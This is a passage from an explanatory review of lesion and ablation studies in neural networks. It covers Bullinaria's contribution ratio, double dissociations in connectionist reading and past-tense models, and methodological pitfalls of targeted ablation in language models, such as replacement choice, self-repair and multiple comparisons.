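These differences result from training. In a network that learned to pronounce English words, Bullinaria measured how further training on one word affected another. Training on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", because both words need the same adjustments to the weights. Training on "pint" made "tint" worse, and training on "comb" had little effect. Regular items therefore reinforce one another, while the adjustments for irregular items partly cancel out. By the end of training, the network's outputs for regular items are correct by a wider margin, so it takes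 more damage to make them wrong.

People with surface dyslexia read regular words much better than irregular ones. One patient, KT, read all the regular and made-up words correctly, but only 47% of the irregular words. Bullinaria's damaged reading networks reproduced this pattern, including the tendency to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular. They did not reproduce phonological dyslexia, the difficulty reading made-up words that Chater cites as a problem for some network models of reading.

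### The contribution ratio

To apply these findings to other networks, a researcher needs some way to tell whether a network is distributed enough. Bullinaria proposes looking at how much each hidden unit contributes to each output. If hidden unit *j* has activity *x*ⱼ, and its connection to output unit *i* has weight *w*ᵢⱼ, its contribution is *c*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. The contribution ratio divides this by the sum of all the contributions to the same output:

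*C* = *c*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *c*ᵢₖ

In Bullinaria's network, an output needs a total of at least 2.2 to be "on". Suppose an output that should be on has an undamaged total of 6. A unit that contributes 0.3 has a ratio of 0.05, and removing it lowers the total to 5.7, so the output stays on. If instead one unit contributes 9 and all the others together contribute −3, the total is still 6, but that unit's ratio is 1.5. Removing it changes the total to −3, which turns the output off. Ratios can exceed 1 because positive and negative contributions cancel.

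Bullinaria compared 10,000 typical ratios in networks with 30 and 100 hidden units. The smaller network had many ratios above 1, while the larger one had very few. He concluded that avoiding artefacts of small scale may take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

The ratio also helps explain why the crossovers disappear. When every contribution is small, removing a random 30% of the hidden units lowers each total by about 30%, whichever units are removed. Bullinaria points out that this is equivalent to multiplying all the weights by 0.7. Two such lesions then differ only in the fraction of the network that survives. The network therefore acts like a system with a single resource, which cannot produce a crossover.

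However, a low contribution ratio does not show that a network lacks modules. If two separate networks of 1,000 hidden units sat side by side, each performing one task, no unit would contribute much to any output, so every ratio would be low. Yet disabling all of one network would abolish one task and leave the other untouched. The ratio can show only whether individual units act as modules, not whether groups of units do.

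### Frequent exceptions and rare rules

Bullinaria argues that Virginia Marchman mistook an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity in an influential 1993 simulation that seemed to contradict his results. Marchman trained a network with 45 hidden units to produce the past tenses of English verbs. She concluded that regular verbs became increasingly vulnerable to damage, while irregular verbs were relatively resistant. But her training presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced the reversal in his own network by presenting irregular items 20 times as often as regular ones. The irregular items were learned sooner and lost later.

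This suggested a way to get a double dissociation from a distributed network. Bullinaria trained new networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. At a ratio of around 30 to 1, the two effects were roughly balanced. Light damage mainly impaired the regular items, and heavy damage mainly impaired the irregular ones.

With one type of damage, this is another resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different relative rates. By choosing the right amount of each type of damage, Bullinaria obtained a true crossover between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, in a network with no modules for either. This result depends on the two types of damage having different effects. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) surveyed the literature in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist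 Networks* and found that researchers have often assumed that different ways of damaging a network have equivalent effects.

The required balance is similar to one in real languages, although Bullinaria himself asks whether it is "rather unnatural". Irregular words tend to become regular or disappear unless people use them often, so most surviving irregular words are common. A dissociation between regular and irregular words could therefore reflect frequency, regularity or both.

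McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced a larger crossover by interfering with a network before it learned. They trained the same network design several times on regular and irregular past tenses. Without interference, it reached 100% on both. When they removed 80% of the connections before training, it reached 75% on regular verbs but only 22% on irregular ones. In another version, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the "d" in "loved". That network scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on irregular ones.

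The intact network handled both kinds of verb with the same units, so inferring two systems would be a mistake. But the second condition changed what the network had the opportunity to learn and did not damage it. The result is therefore a reason for caution about inferring separate systems from developmental disorders or from comparisons between networks with different training. It is less relevant to ablations in copies of one trained network, where the learning is the same.

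### Abstract and concrete words

The best-known simulation of a double dissociation concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Most people with the disorder read concrete words like "table" better than abstract words like "justice". One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while another, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. Their scores form a crossover, although Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, knew of no other patient who read abstract words better.

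Plaut and Shallice built several networks that converted a word's spelling into its meaning and that meaning into its pronunciation. The one they used to study concreteness learned 40 words. It had 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. A layer of 10 hidden units connected spelling to meaning, and another layer of 10 connected meaning to sound.

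The network also had "clean-up" units, including 10 for meaning. The meaning units repeatedly exchange activity with these 10 units until the pattern settles. Training makes the correct meaning of each word an attractor, a stable pattern that draws in similar patterns. If the spelling produces a slightly wrong set of features, this loop can often correct it.

Following earlier theories, Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more semantic features than abstract words. "Dog", for instance, might have features for legs, fur and a typical size, while a word like "fact" has fewer features.

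Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, removed connections at two places in this network. Cutting connections between the letter units and the hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. After damage near the letter units, the meaning units receive an incomplete pattern. A concrete word may still have enough correct features for the clean-up loop to restore the rest, but an abstract word has fewer features to begin with. Damage to the loop mainly affects concrete words because they rely on it heavily, whereas abstract words depend more on the direct path from spelling to meaning.

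The effects varied across lesions of equal size, and Plaut warned that this spread raises doubts about drawing conclusions from single patients. According to Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Plaut found that each site had a typical effect, but random damage at either site could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have damage in the same place.

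Malharin and colleagues tested whether this would still happen in a simpler network, with no hidden layer or clean-up units. Letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten such networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of either the connections from the letters or the connections among the meaning units. Damage to the connections from the letters usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had the opposite deficit. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only concrete-word deficits.

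This network's design may explain why only one site produced both deficits. Each word has at most four letters, so each meaning unit receives input from at most four letter units. Cutting one of those connections can remove a quarter or more of the spelling information the unit receives. A meaning unit has over a hundred connections with other meaning units, so losing a few matters less. This is consistent with the study's finding that results varied less from copy to copy after damage among the meaning units.

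Malharin and colleagues also used a lenient criterion for a double dissociation. They measured how far each damaged network's output was from the correct pattern, and counted a network as having a disproportionate deficit for one kind of word if its average error was larger for that kind. They required only one example in each direction. They compared errors within each simulated patient, between categories of word with different numbers of features, which is weaker evidence than a crossover. The study shows that lesions at a single site can produce larger errors for either kind of word, but not that they can abolish performance on one kind and spare the other.

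### Is the dispute about a word?

Plaut called his result a double dissociation without modularity. Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks it agrees with his own. The two sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so damaging them naturally has opposite effects. In his view, the only disagreement is over whether to call the sites "modules". Plaut had noted that authors define the term differently, and Bullinaria suggests that researchers would cause less confusion by describing their models without using the word.

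Bullinaria's view mostly holds for the typical effects of the lesions. Both sides agree on where the damage was, what it did and why. The sites make the two abilities at least partly separable. Neither site is strongly specialised for one kind of word, since the network uses both sites to process both kinds. The case for functional modularity is weaker still, because the meaning units and clean-up units constantly exchange activity.

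Plaut's network has a path that converts spelling to meaning and a loop that corrects the result. It does not have one part for concrete words and another for abstract words, though a researcher who had only the scores of PW and CAV would naturally infer that it does. Even if the path and the loop count as modules, the researcher would be right that there are two modules but wrong about what they do.

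Calling the sites modules also doesn't explain why lesions at one site could produce either deficit. Bullinaria's own work offers a better explanation. Each hidden and clean-up layer in Plaut's network had only 10 units, and even 30 were too few to avoid artefacts in Bullinaria's simpler network. A few connections may have had a large effect on particular words, and with only 40 words, a handful of errors could change which category was more impaired. A larger version of Plaut's network would test this explanation. If it is correct, opposite deficits from the same site should become rarer as the layers grow, while the difference between the two sites should remain.

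### The tails of a bell curve

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, focused on how the effects of lesions varied rather than on their average effect. Their network had 130 inputs, 200 hidden units and 160 outputs, and it learned to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns (26 irregular) and the past tenses of 946 verbs (122 irregular). They then made 1,065 lesions in copies of one trained network. Each lesion removed a random 3% of the connections, so the lesions were equally severe and differed only in which connections were missing.

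The scores for each kind of word formed a skewed bell curve, with most lesions causing moderate impairment and a few causing very little or a great deal. Scores on different kinds of word were only partly correlated. Some lesions impaired irregular nouns much more than regular verbs, and others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett could easily choose a pair of lesions that formed a double dissociation, even though one network performed both tasks and every lesion was the same size. Like Goldberg, they point out that journals report the unusual patients.

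Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 random lesions and, for each one, subtracts the score on task B from the score on task A. Suppose also that the differences are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 95% of the lesions will then show a difference of less than 10 points in either direction. But the largest of 1,000 values from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 16 points here. The researcher should therefore expect one lesion to leave the score on task A about 16 points above the score on task B, and another to leave it about 16 points below.

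If the two tasks average 80% after both lesions, the first lesion gives scores of 88 and 72, and the second gives 72 and 88. This is a clear crossover, and the researcher found it only by looking at enough lesions. The expected extremes increase slowly with the number of lesions:

| Random lesions | Largest expected difference in each direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points |
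| 10,000 | 19 points |

Repeating the test would not expose the problem. With the same connections missing and the same test items, the network will usually give the same answers, so the 16-point difference will reappear. The difference is real, but it arose because of which connections the random procedure happened to select. To judge whether it is unusual, the researcher has to compare it with the effects of other random lesions of the same size. New test items would instead help show whether the lesion impairs task B in general or only the items in the first test.

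The bell curve is wider when there are fewer test items. Before any damage, Juola and Plunkett's network got 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, and they expressed later scores as percentages of this baseline. Each of those 20 nouns was worth five percentage points, while each of the roughly 800 correct regular verbs was worth about an eighth of a point. If every word independently had an 80% chance of surviving a lesion, the standard deviation would be about 9 points for the irregular nouns and 1.4 for the regular verbs. A few nouns could therefore account for some of the striking differences.

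Juola and Plunkett also chose conditions that favoured large effects. They stopped training as soon as the network had seen every word, because its performance was then at its worst and most sensitive to damage. Some lesions raised scores above the baseline. A network with more training and spare capacity would probably have given a narrower curve.

The curve need not be centred on zero, either. If lesions favoured task A by 10 points on average, with the same spread, the extremes among 1,000 lesions would be about 26 points in favour of A and 6 in favour of B. Such a shift may explain why few lesions in Juola and Plunkett's simulation left irregular verbs much better preserved than regular ones. The dissociations in Plunkett and Bandelow's later simulation were similarly lopsided.

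These findings are compatible with Bullinaria's. His damage curves average over many items and outputs, so they show the typical effect of losing a given amount of the network. Juola and Plunkett show how far individual lesions can depart from that typical effect. If a researcher reports one striking pair of lesions without the rest of the distribution, readers can't tell whether the effect is typical or an outlier.

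### Deficits and internal structure

Researchers can also ablate every hidden unit in turn instead of choosing units at random. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) did this in *Functional localization and double dissociations* and compared the deficit from each ablation with what that unit responded to in the intact network. They gave one task, the rule and sub-rule problem, to 20 networks with 16 hidden units each. On average, about five ablations per network hurt performance more on sub-rule items, about four hurt it more on rule items, and the rest hurt both about equally or neither.

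Medler and colleagues analysed one network in detail and found that the deficits matched the units' responses well. Ten units each responded to a single input digit, and ablating them mainly impaired the rule items. Three responded to the special sub-rule patterns, and ablating them mainly impaired those patterns. Another three had no interpretable pattern of response, and ablating them made little difference. Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialisation among the parts. Bullinaria and Chater, however, had found no identifiable function in the crucial units of a network of the same size trained on the same problem. One possible reason is that Medler and colleagues' network used a different kind of hidden unit, which responds only to a narrow range of inputs and may be easier to interpret.

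The match was less exact in a second task, classifying simple logical arguments. In a network with nine hidden units, ablating one unit caused errors only on arguments with "if … then", and ablating another caused errors only on arguments with "not both … and". The first unit also responded to "not both … and", even though this perfect double dissociation seems to identify one unit for each kind of argument. Medler and colleagues infer that the first unit's role was broader than its deficit suggested, and that anyone relying on the deficits alone would have misunderstood the network.

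Another possibility is that the unit responds to "not both … and" but the network doesn't use that response. Or the network might use the response but perform equally well without it, because the other units are sufficient. Ablating the unit alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, since performance is perfect in both cases, but ablating it together with other units might. If removing it makes no difference in the intact network but causes errors once another unit is missing, then it does contribute to both kinds of argument.

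### Random damage and chosen targets

Bullinaria's main result is that, under random damage, double dissociations between tasks of matched frequency tend to disappear as networks grow, provided no unit has much influence. Their disappearance doesn't show that large networks lack modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network in which 100 units handle long multiplication, another 100 handle long division, and 200 more do everything else. A lesion that removes five of the 400 units at random has about a 24% chance of leaving the division units intact. If it removes 20, the chance is only about 0.3%. Large random lesions will therefore almost always damage both modules.

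A researcher who knew where the modules were could disable all 100 multiplication units without affecting division. The same amount of random damage would almost certainly impair both. Random lesions measure how performance changes when a network loses a given share of its parts, while targeted ablations measure what it can do without particular parts. The absence of double dissociations after random lesions is therefore weak evidence about what targeted ablations would find.

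For the same reason, results from random lesions cannot show that a double dissociation from targeted ablation is trustworthy. If a researcher chooses units because they seem to matter for one task, as Han and colleagues did, the damage no longer spreads evenly across the network. Even if each unit has a low contribution ratio, many units selected because they favour the same task can have a large combined effect.

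Juola and Plunkett suggest that random variation could produce dissociations between any groups of words, whether "irregular nouns" or "words with even parity". No theory of language would assign words with even parity to a module, so they could serve as a control. A researcher could apply the same selection method to arbitrary groups of the same size. If the method finds units whose removal impairs words with even parity and spares the rest, and the effect is as large as the one for irregular nouns, the original dissociation provides little evidence that the network treats irregular nouns as a distinct category.

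## How ablation choices shape the result

Targeted ablation involves more choices than random damage. The researcher chooses the tasks, finds the parts of the network that matter for each one, disables them, measures performance on every task, and compares the drops in performance with controls. A poor choice at any step can produce a double dissociation between tasks that share mechanisms, or hide one between tasks that don't.

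### Choosing the tasks

Researchers often build a task from minimal pairs, pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and require different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues kept only the pairs for which a model answered both inputs correctly. They excluded a task for any model that got both right on fewer than 60% of the task's pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

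This filter matters because an ablation can't remove an ability that the network lacks. Han and colleagues also ran GPT-2, a much older and smaller language model, without the filter. GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions in a pair, so it got both right on only 3% of formal-reasoning pairs, 5% of physical ones and 9% of social ones. Even a perfectly selective ablation could barely lower these scores.

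Tasks can also share features unrelated to the ability being tested. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks in Han and colleagues' study use the same layout, with two solved examples followed by a third case. Neurons that handle this layout would matter for all seven tasks and could be mistaken for physical-reasoning neurons. Shared vocabulary poses a similar risk, since social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording and compared this grouping with one based on shared neurons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, shared neurons scored 0.78 and the best of four text measures scored 0.39.

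Wording is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the layout could still contribute. Three of the nine social tasks also begin with two solved examples, so if the layout matters, ablating the physical-reasoning neurons should harm those three tasks more than the other six.

### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers can select units with a localiser, a method from brain imaging that records activity during two kinds of input and picks the units whose activity differs most. Neuroscientists find language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to lists of non-words, and Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same contrast on language models. When they zeroed the selected units, performance fell.

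Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that this result identifies a language network. Some neurons have outputs up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. These outputs tend to differ by large amounts between any two kinds of input, so a localiser is likely to select these neurons. Models depend on them so heavily that even storing their values less precisely can severely degrade performance. A researcher who zeroed them and measured only language tasks would mistake general damage for a language deficit.

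Attribution patching also asks whether a difference in activity affects the answer. Han and colleagues calculated a score for each neuron *i*:

attribution of *i* = (*z*ᵢ on the original input − *z*ᵢ on the alternative input) × ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the neuron's output and *L* is the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. The last term, the gradient, is how much that preference changes per unit of the neuron's output. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for "The keys on the table" and 1 for "The key on the table", and each extra unit of output raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with the same outputs but a gradient of zero scores zero, since the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

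Attribution patching is faster than ablating neurons one at a time. The models in the study had between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each, and individual ablation would take a separate run for every neuron on every example. Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients.

Gradient-based scoring has the disadvantage of assuming a straight-line relationship between a neuron's output and the model's preference. Suppose the preference rises until the neuron's output reaches 1 and then levels off. At an output of 3, the gradient, and so the neuron's score, is zero, even though replacing the 3 with a 0 would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by calculating gradients at several points between the two inputs. They also rank parts by the absolute value of the score, which includes parts that work against the correct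 answer, whereas Han and colleagues kept only positive scores. Which parts count as important for a task therefore depends partly on the scoring rule.

Whichever method researchers use to select parts of a network, they need to test those parts on tasks that played no role in the selection. Suppose each neuron's contribution to task A is a random draw from a normal distribution, and its contribution to task B is an independent draw. The top 0.1% of neurons for A will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on A and about the mean on B, and the top 0.1% for B will show the reverse. Ablating the two sets would produce a strong double dissociation even though the network has no organisation beyond chance.

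A third task, C, can expose the problem. If A and C both test grammar and the contributions are unrelated, ablating A's neurons will harm C no more than it harms B. Testing on other tasks, as Han and colleagues did, is a weaker check when those tasks are closely related. Three of their eight language tasks concern agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those", and neurons that matter for all three might serve only that rule. It is better evidence of specialisation if the ablation also harms a different kind of language task, such as knowing that sapphires are gems.

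### What a contrast leaves out

Localisers and attribution patching both subtract activity in one condition from activity in another, so they miss whatever is the same in both conditions. For example, a model solving 86 + 15 or 86 + 16 has to recognise the digits, identify the operation and produce a number. A neuron that contributes to these steps may have almost the same output for both problems. Its attribution score will then be close to zero, even if the model would perform badly without it. The highest scores go to neurons that carry the difference between adding 15 and adding 16.

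Two tasks could therefore use mostly the same components and still have completely different top neurons. Chater imagines mechanisms that overlap except for one tiny component each. This method would make them look entirely separate, because the contrast selects those components and cancels everything else.

In brain imaging, this cancellation is often the purpose of the contrast. Hanna and colleagues note that visual areas should be equally active when people read sentences and non-words, so a language localiser leaves them out. The contrast helps to find what is distinctive about language, but it can't show that language shares nothing with other abilities.

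Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of parts and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task, and found that the circuits for all their tasks shared every MLP layer. But they compared near-identical inputs, and this comparison would miss an individual neuron that behaves identically on both. It would rarely miss a whole layer, which is so large that some of its activity will nearly always differ between two inputs.

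The ablation can miss a neuron's role for the same reason. Han and colleagues replaced each selected neuron's output with its output on the other member of the test pair. If a language neuron has the same output for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, this swap changes nothing, even if arithmetic depends on the neuron. In one model, they also tried two other kinds of replacement, and ablating language neurons still lowered performance on other domains by less than one percentage point. The swap therefore doesn't explain those neurons' selective effects. This check can't reveal anything about the neurons that the original contrast missed.

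A different test is to keep the selected parts and ablate everything else. Hanna and colleagues measure the result as faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅)

Here *m* is the intact model's performance, *m*_C is its performance with only the circuit intact, and *m*_∅ is its performance on the alternative input. If these are 4, 3.25 and −1, then *F* = 4.25/5 = 0.85, the minimum Hanna and colleagues required. They argue that such circuits are sufficient for a task as well as necessary. But the "ablated" remainder still behaves as it would on a near-identical input, so any computation common to both inputs still runs. High faithfulness therefore shows that the circuit carries what distinguishes the inputs, but doesn't show whether it could perform the task alone.

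A broader contrast, such as one between an arithmetic problem and unrelated text, can reveal more of the shared components. It also introduces irrelevant differences, so researchers learn most by using both narrow and broad contrasts.

### What replaces the missing activity

A network can't run with a gap in it, so disabling a part means giving it some other output.

| Ablation | The part's new output | Main difficulty |
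|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The part may never normally output 0 |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs | Preserves anything constant across that set |
| Resample | Its output on another, randomly chosen input | Inserts information about the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input with a different answer | Preserves what the two inputs share and favours a wrong answer |
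| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm on a task | Preserves anything constant across the task |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a part's output can harm the network's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the network needs, and only this effect measures what the part contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later parts treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

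Zeroing is especially prone to spoofing, where the replacement value itself disrupts later layers. Suppose a neuron normally outputs between 4 and 6, and later layers have adapted to that range. Because 0 is far outside it, zeroing the neuron can disturb parts that a task relies on, even if the neuron itself is irrelevant to that task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components must stay intact to maintain good performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Such disturbance can hide a dissociation, because zeroing either of two specialised parts may disrupt both tasks. It can also create a dissociation if one task tolerates the disturbance better.

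Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. It fixes the part at the constant *a*\* that makes the ablated network's outputs as close as possible to the intact network's:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[loss(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))]

*M*(*x*) is the intact network's output on input *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output with the part fixed at *a*, and E is the average over the task's inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm than the best constant, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

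Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zeroing. If the loss beyond that from optimal ablation is all due to spoofing, as they argue, then almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from removing the information it carried.

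Optimal ablation can also mislead cross-task comparisons by hiding a part's importance. Suppose a part only signals whether the input is an arithmetic problem. On a set of arithmetic problems, the constant that best preserves performance is the one that gives this signal, so the part will appear unimportant. Mean ablation has the same problem if the researcher averages over arithmetic problems, but less so if the average is over general text.

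The choice of replacement also affects the size of the reported loss. In one of Han and colleagues' models, ablating the neurons for one formal-reasoning task cut accuracy on the other formal-reasoning tasks by an average of 32.9 points with counterfactual replacement, 8.0 with the mean and 6.2 with zero. A larger loss is expected with counterfactual replacement because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so the mean and zero figures are a better guide to how much the model would lose without those neurons. Under all three methods, losses were greater within domains than across them, which supports the dissociation.

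### Measuring the damage

An ablation can weaken a network equally on two tasks but reduce its accuracy on only one. Suppose it lowers the network's preference for the correct answer by 1 on every item in both tasks. If that preference was 0.5 on every item in task A and 3 on every item in task B, accuracy falls from 100% to zero on A and stays at 100% on B. Matching the tasks on baseline accuracy would not have prevented this, because both started at 100%. Average accuracy in Han and colleagues' four domains ranged from 81% to 85%, which rules out large differences in difficulty but not in the strength of these preferences. Reporting changes in preference alongside accuracy would help. A difference in initial preference would normally make the same task look fragile whichever part the researcher ablates, so by itself it explains a single dissociation better than a crossover.

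Researchers should also compare a selective loss with the effects of several random ablations of the same size, because those effects vary widely. The random sets should match the selected parts in layer and typical output, since an early layer or a neuron with huge outputs may be important for everything. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) follow part of this rule by comparing types of component only at the same layer, in the same model and with the same severity of damage.

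Severity itself is worth varying. Han and colleagues repeated their experiment in one model with four different cut-offs:

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The domains look almost independent under the smallest ablation and substantially shared under the largest, so the whole curve is more informative than either result alone. Causing a loss of about 15 points in other domains took ablating about 100 times as many neurons as causing a similar loss in the target domain, which is good evidence that the ranking of neurons captures something specific to each domain. However, losses in other domains grow with each larger ablation, so the data show no natural boundary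 where one module ends.

Testing only one weak level of damage can also miss a real difference between components. Roll and colleagues set between 25% and 100% of a component's weights to zero. In a model with 7 billion weights, damage to one layer produced no detectable language symptoms. When they damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of one feed-forward component's weights caused repetitive loops in 41% of responses, while equally severe damage to attention caused them in about 2%.

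Testing many tasks also increases the risk of false positives. With 46 tasks, there are 2,070 ways to ablate the neurons for one task and measure the effect on another. If none of these ablations had a real effect, about 100 would still pass a test at the 5% level. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) used language models to predict brain recordings, removed candidate mechanisms from the models' representations, and ran 300 checks for double dissociations between pairs of mechanisms. One passed, and Jia's controls explained it away. If each check had an independent 1% chance of passing by accident, the chance of at least one accidental pass would be 95%.

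The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes about 0.00017 for 300 tests. But pairs that share a task are not independent. Han and colleagues instead shuffled the domain labels among their tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between within-domain and cross-domain effects. This preserves the relationships among the measurements and tests the overall pattern rather than any particular pair.

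Negative results need controls too, because a test may miss a dissociation if it is too weak. As a positive control, Jia planted a known signal in simulated data to confirm that the method could detect one.

### When the rest of the network responds

An ablation changes the input to every later part of the network, and those parts may offset the damage, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the model's original answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce support for the leading answer, also reduced it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost support.

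Some researchers had attributed networks' ability to cope with missing parts to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they saw the same ability in a model trained without dropout. They warn that a part may be important even if ablating it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating individual attention heads in several model families. They measured it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with the fall in that score after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes later parts of the model overcompensated, so the ablated model did better than the intact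 one.

Some self-repair occurs without a backup system coming into use. Suppose one part adds 1 to an answer's score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, and the ablation correctly measures the first part's net contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the network's combined activity to a standard size before the network chooses a word. Removing a head tends to shrink the combined activity, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. Zeroing the head makes this effect particularly strong.

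Layers correct one another in undamaged networks as well. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. If two contributions are equally large, a value of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer therefore also changes the next layer's correction.

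Self-repair can create a false dissociation if it works better for some tasks than for others. Suppose a part contributes 1 unit to performance on each of tasks A and B. If later parts restore 70% of the loss on A but only 10% on B, the measured losses are 0.3 and 0.9, and the part seems to serve mainly B. If another part has the opposite pattern of backup, the two ablations form a double dissociation, even though each part contributes equally to both tasks. Ablating a part together with its likely backups, or measuring how later parts change, can help expose these false dissociations.

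Neuroscientists have encountered the opposite error, in which an intervention exaggerates a part's importance. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that temporarily silencing Nif, a brain region in songbirds, severely degraded the birds' learned courtship songs, but birds with permanent Nif lesions recovered their songs within days. Silencing Nif had disrupted HVC, another song area that receives signals from it. After a permanent lesion, HVC's activity recovered along with the song, so HVC could evidently support the song without Nif once it had recovered from the sudden loss. In rats, the effects of temporary silencing and permanent lesions of motor cortex differed in a similar way.

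Permanent lesions can also mislead, because the brain can compensate for the damage. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, describes two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either one causes only a temporary deficit because the other compensates, and the deficit lasts only if an animal loses both. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds that regained their songs 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC, even though some of the brain activity remained abnormal. The neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of what is happening.

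Ablating a network is more like silencing the songbird brain area Nif than like lesioning it. The remaining weights stay fixed, so later layers can't adapt the way the bird's brain can in the days after a lesion. Retraining the network after the ablation would let them adapt, but the network might also learn a new way to do the task.

### Do subtractivity and universality hold?

Subtractivity is the assumption that damage only removes components. Ablation satisfies it better than brain injury does in one respect, because an ablated network does not grow new connections or learn new strategies. Any self-repair uses only components that were already there.

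The ablated network may not behave like the original minus one function, as subtractivity assumes. A counterfactual replacement adds false information, and zeroing can put later layers into states that no input would produce. The remaining parts may then compute something new, like the faulty gates in Chater and Ganis's circuit. Subtractivity is most plausible when the replacement stays within the part's normal range and several kinds of replacement give similar results.

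Universality, the assumption that all normal minds share one architecture, holds exactly for copies of one trained network but is much less certain across networks. There is no reason to expect neuron 500 to serve the same purpose in two networks with the same design but different random starting weights, though a method may still find the same organisation in both. Someone who only wants to modify one model can ignore this, but anyone making a claim about language models in general has to identify what stays the same across separately trained models.

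### Relevance, role and organisation

Even a well-controlled ablation provides only part of the evidence needed to establish functional modularity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate three claims that researchers often conflate. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Mechanistic organisation is the way parts with different roles depend on one another. They argue that each claim needs its own evidence. They cite the songbird experiments and self-repair to show that an intervention's effect depends on the rest of the system as well as the target.

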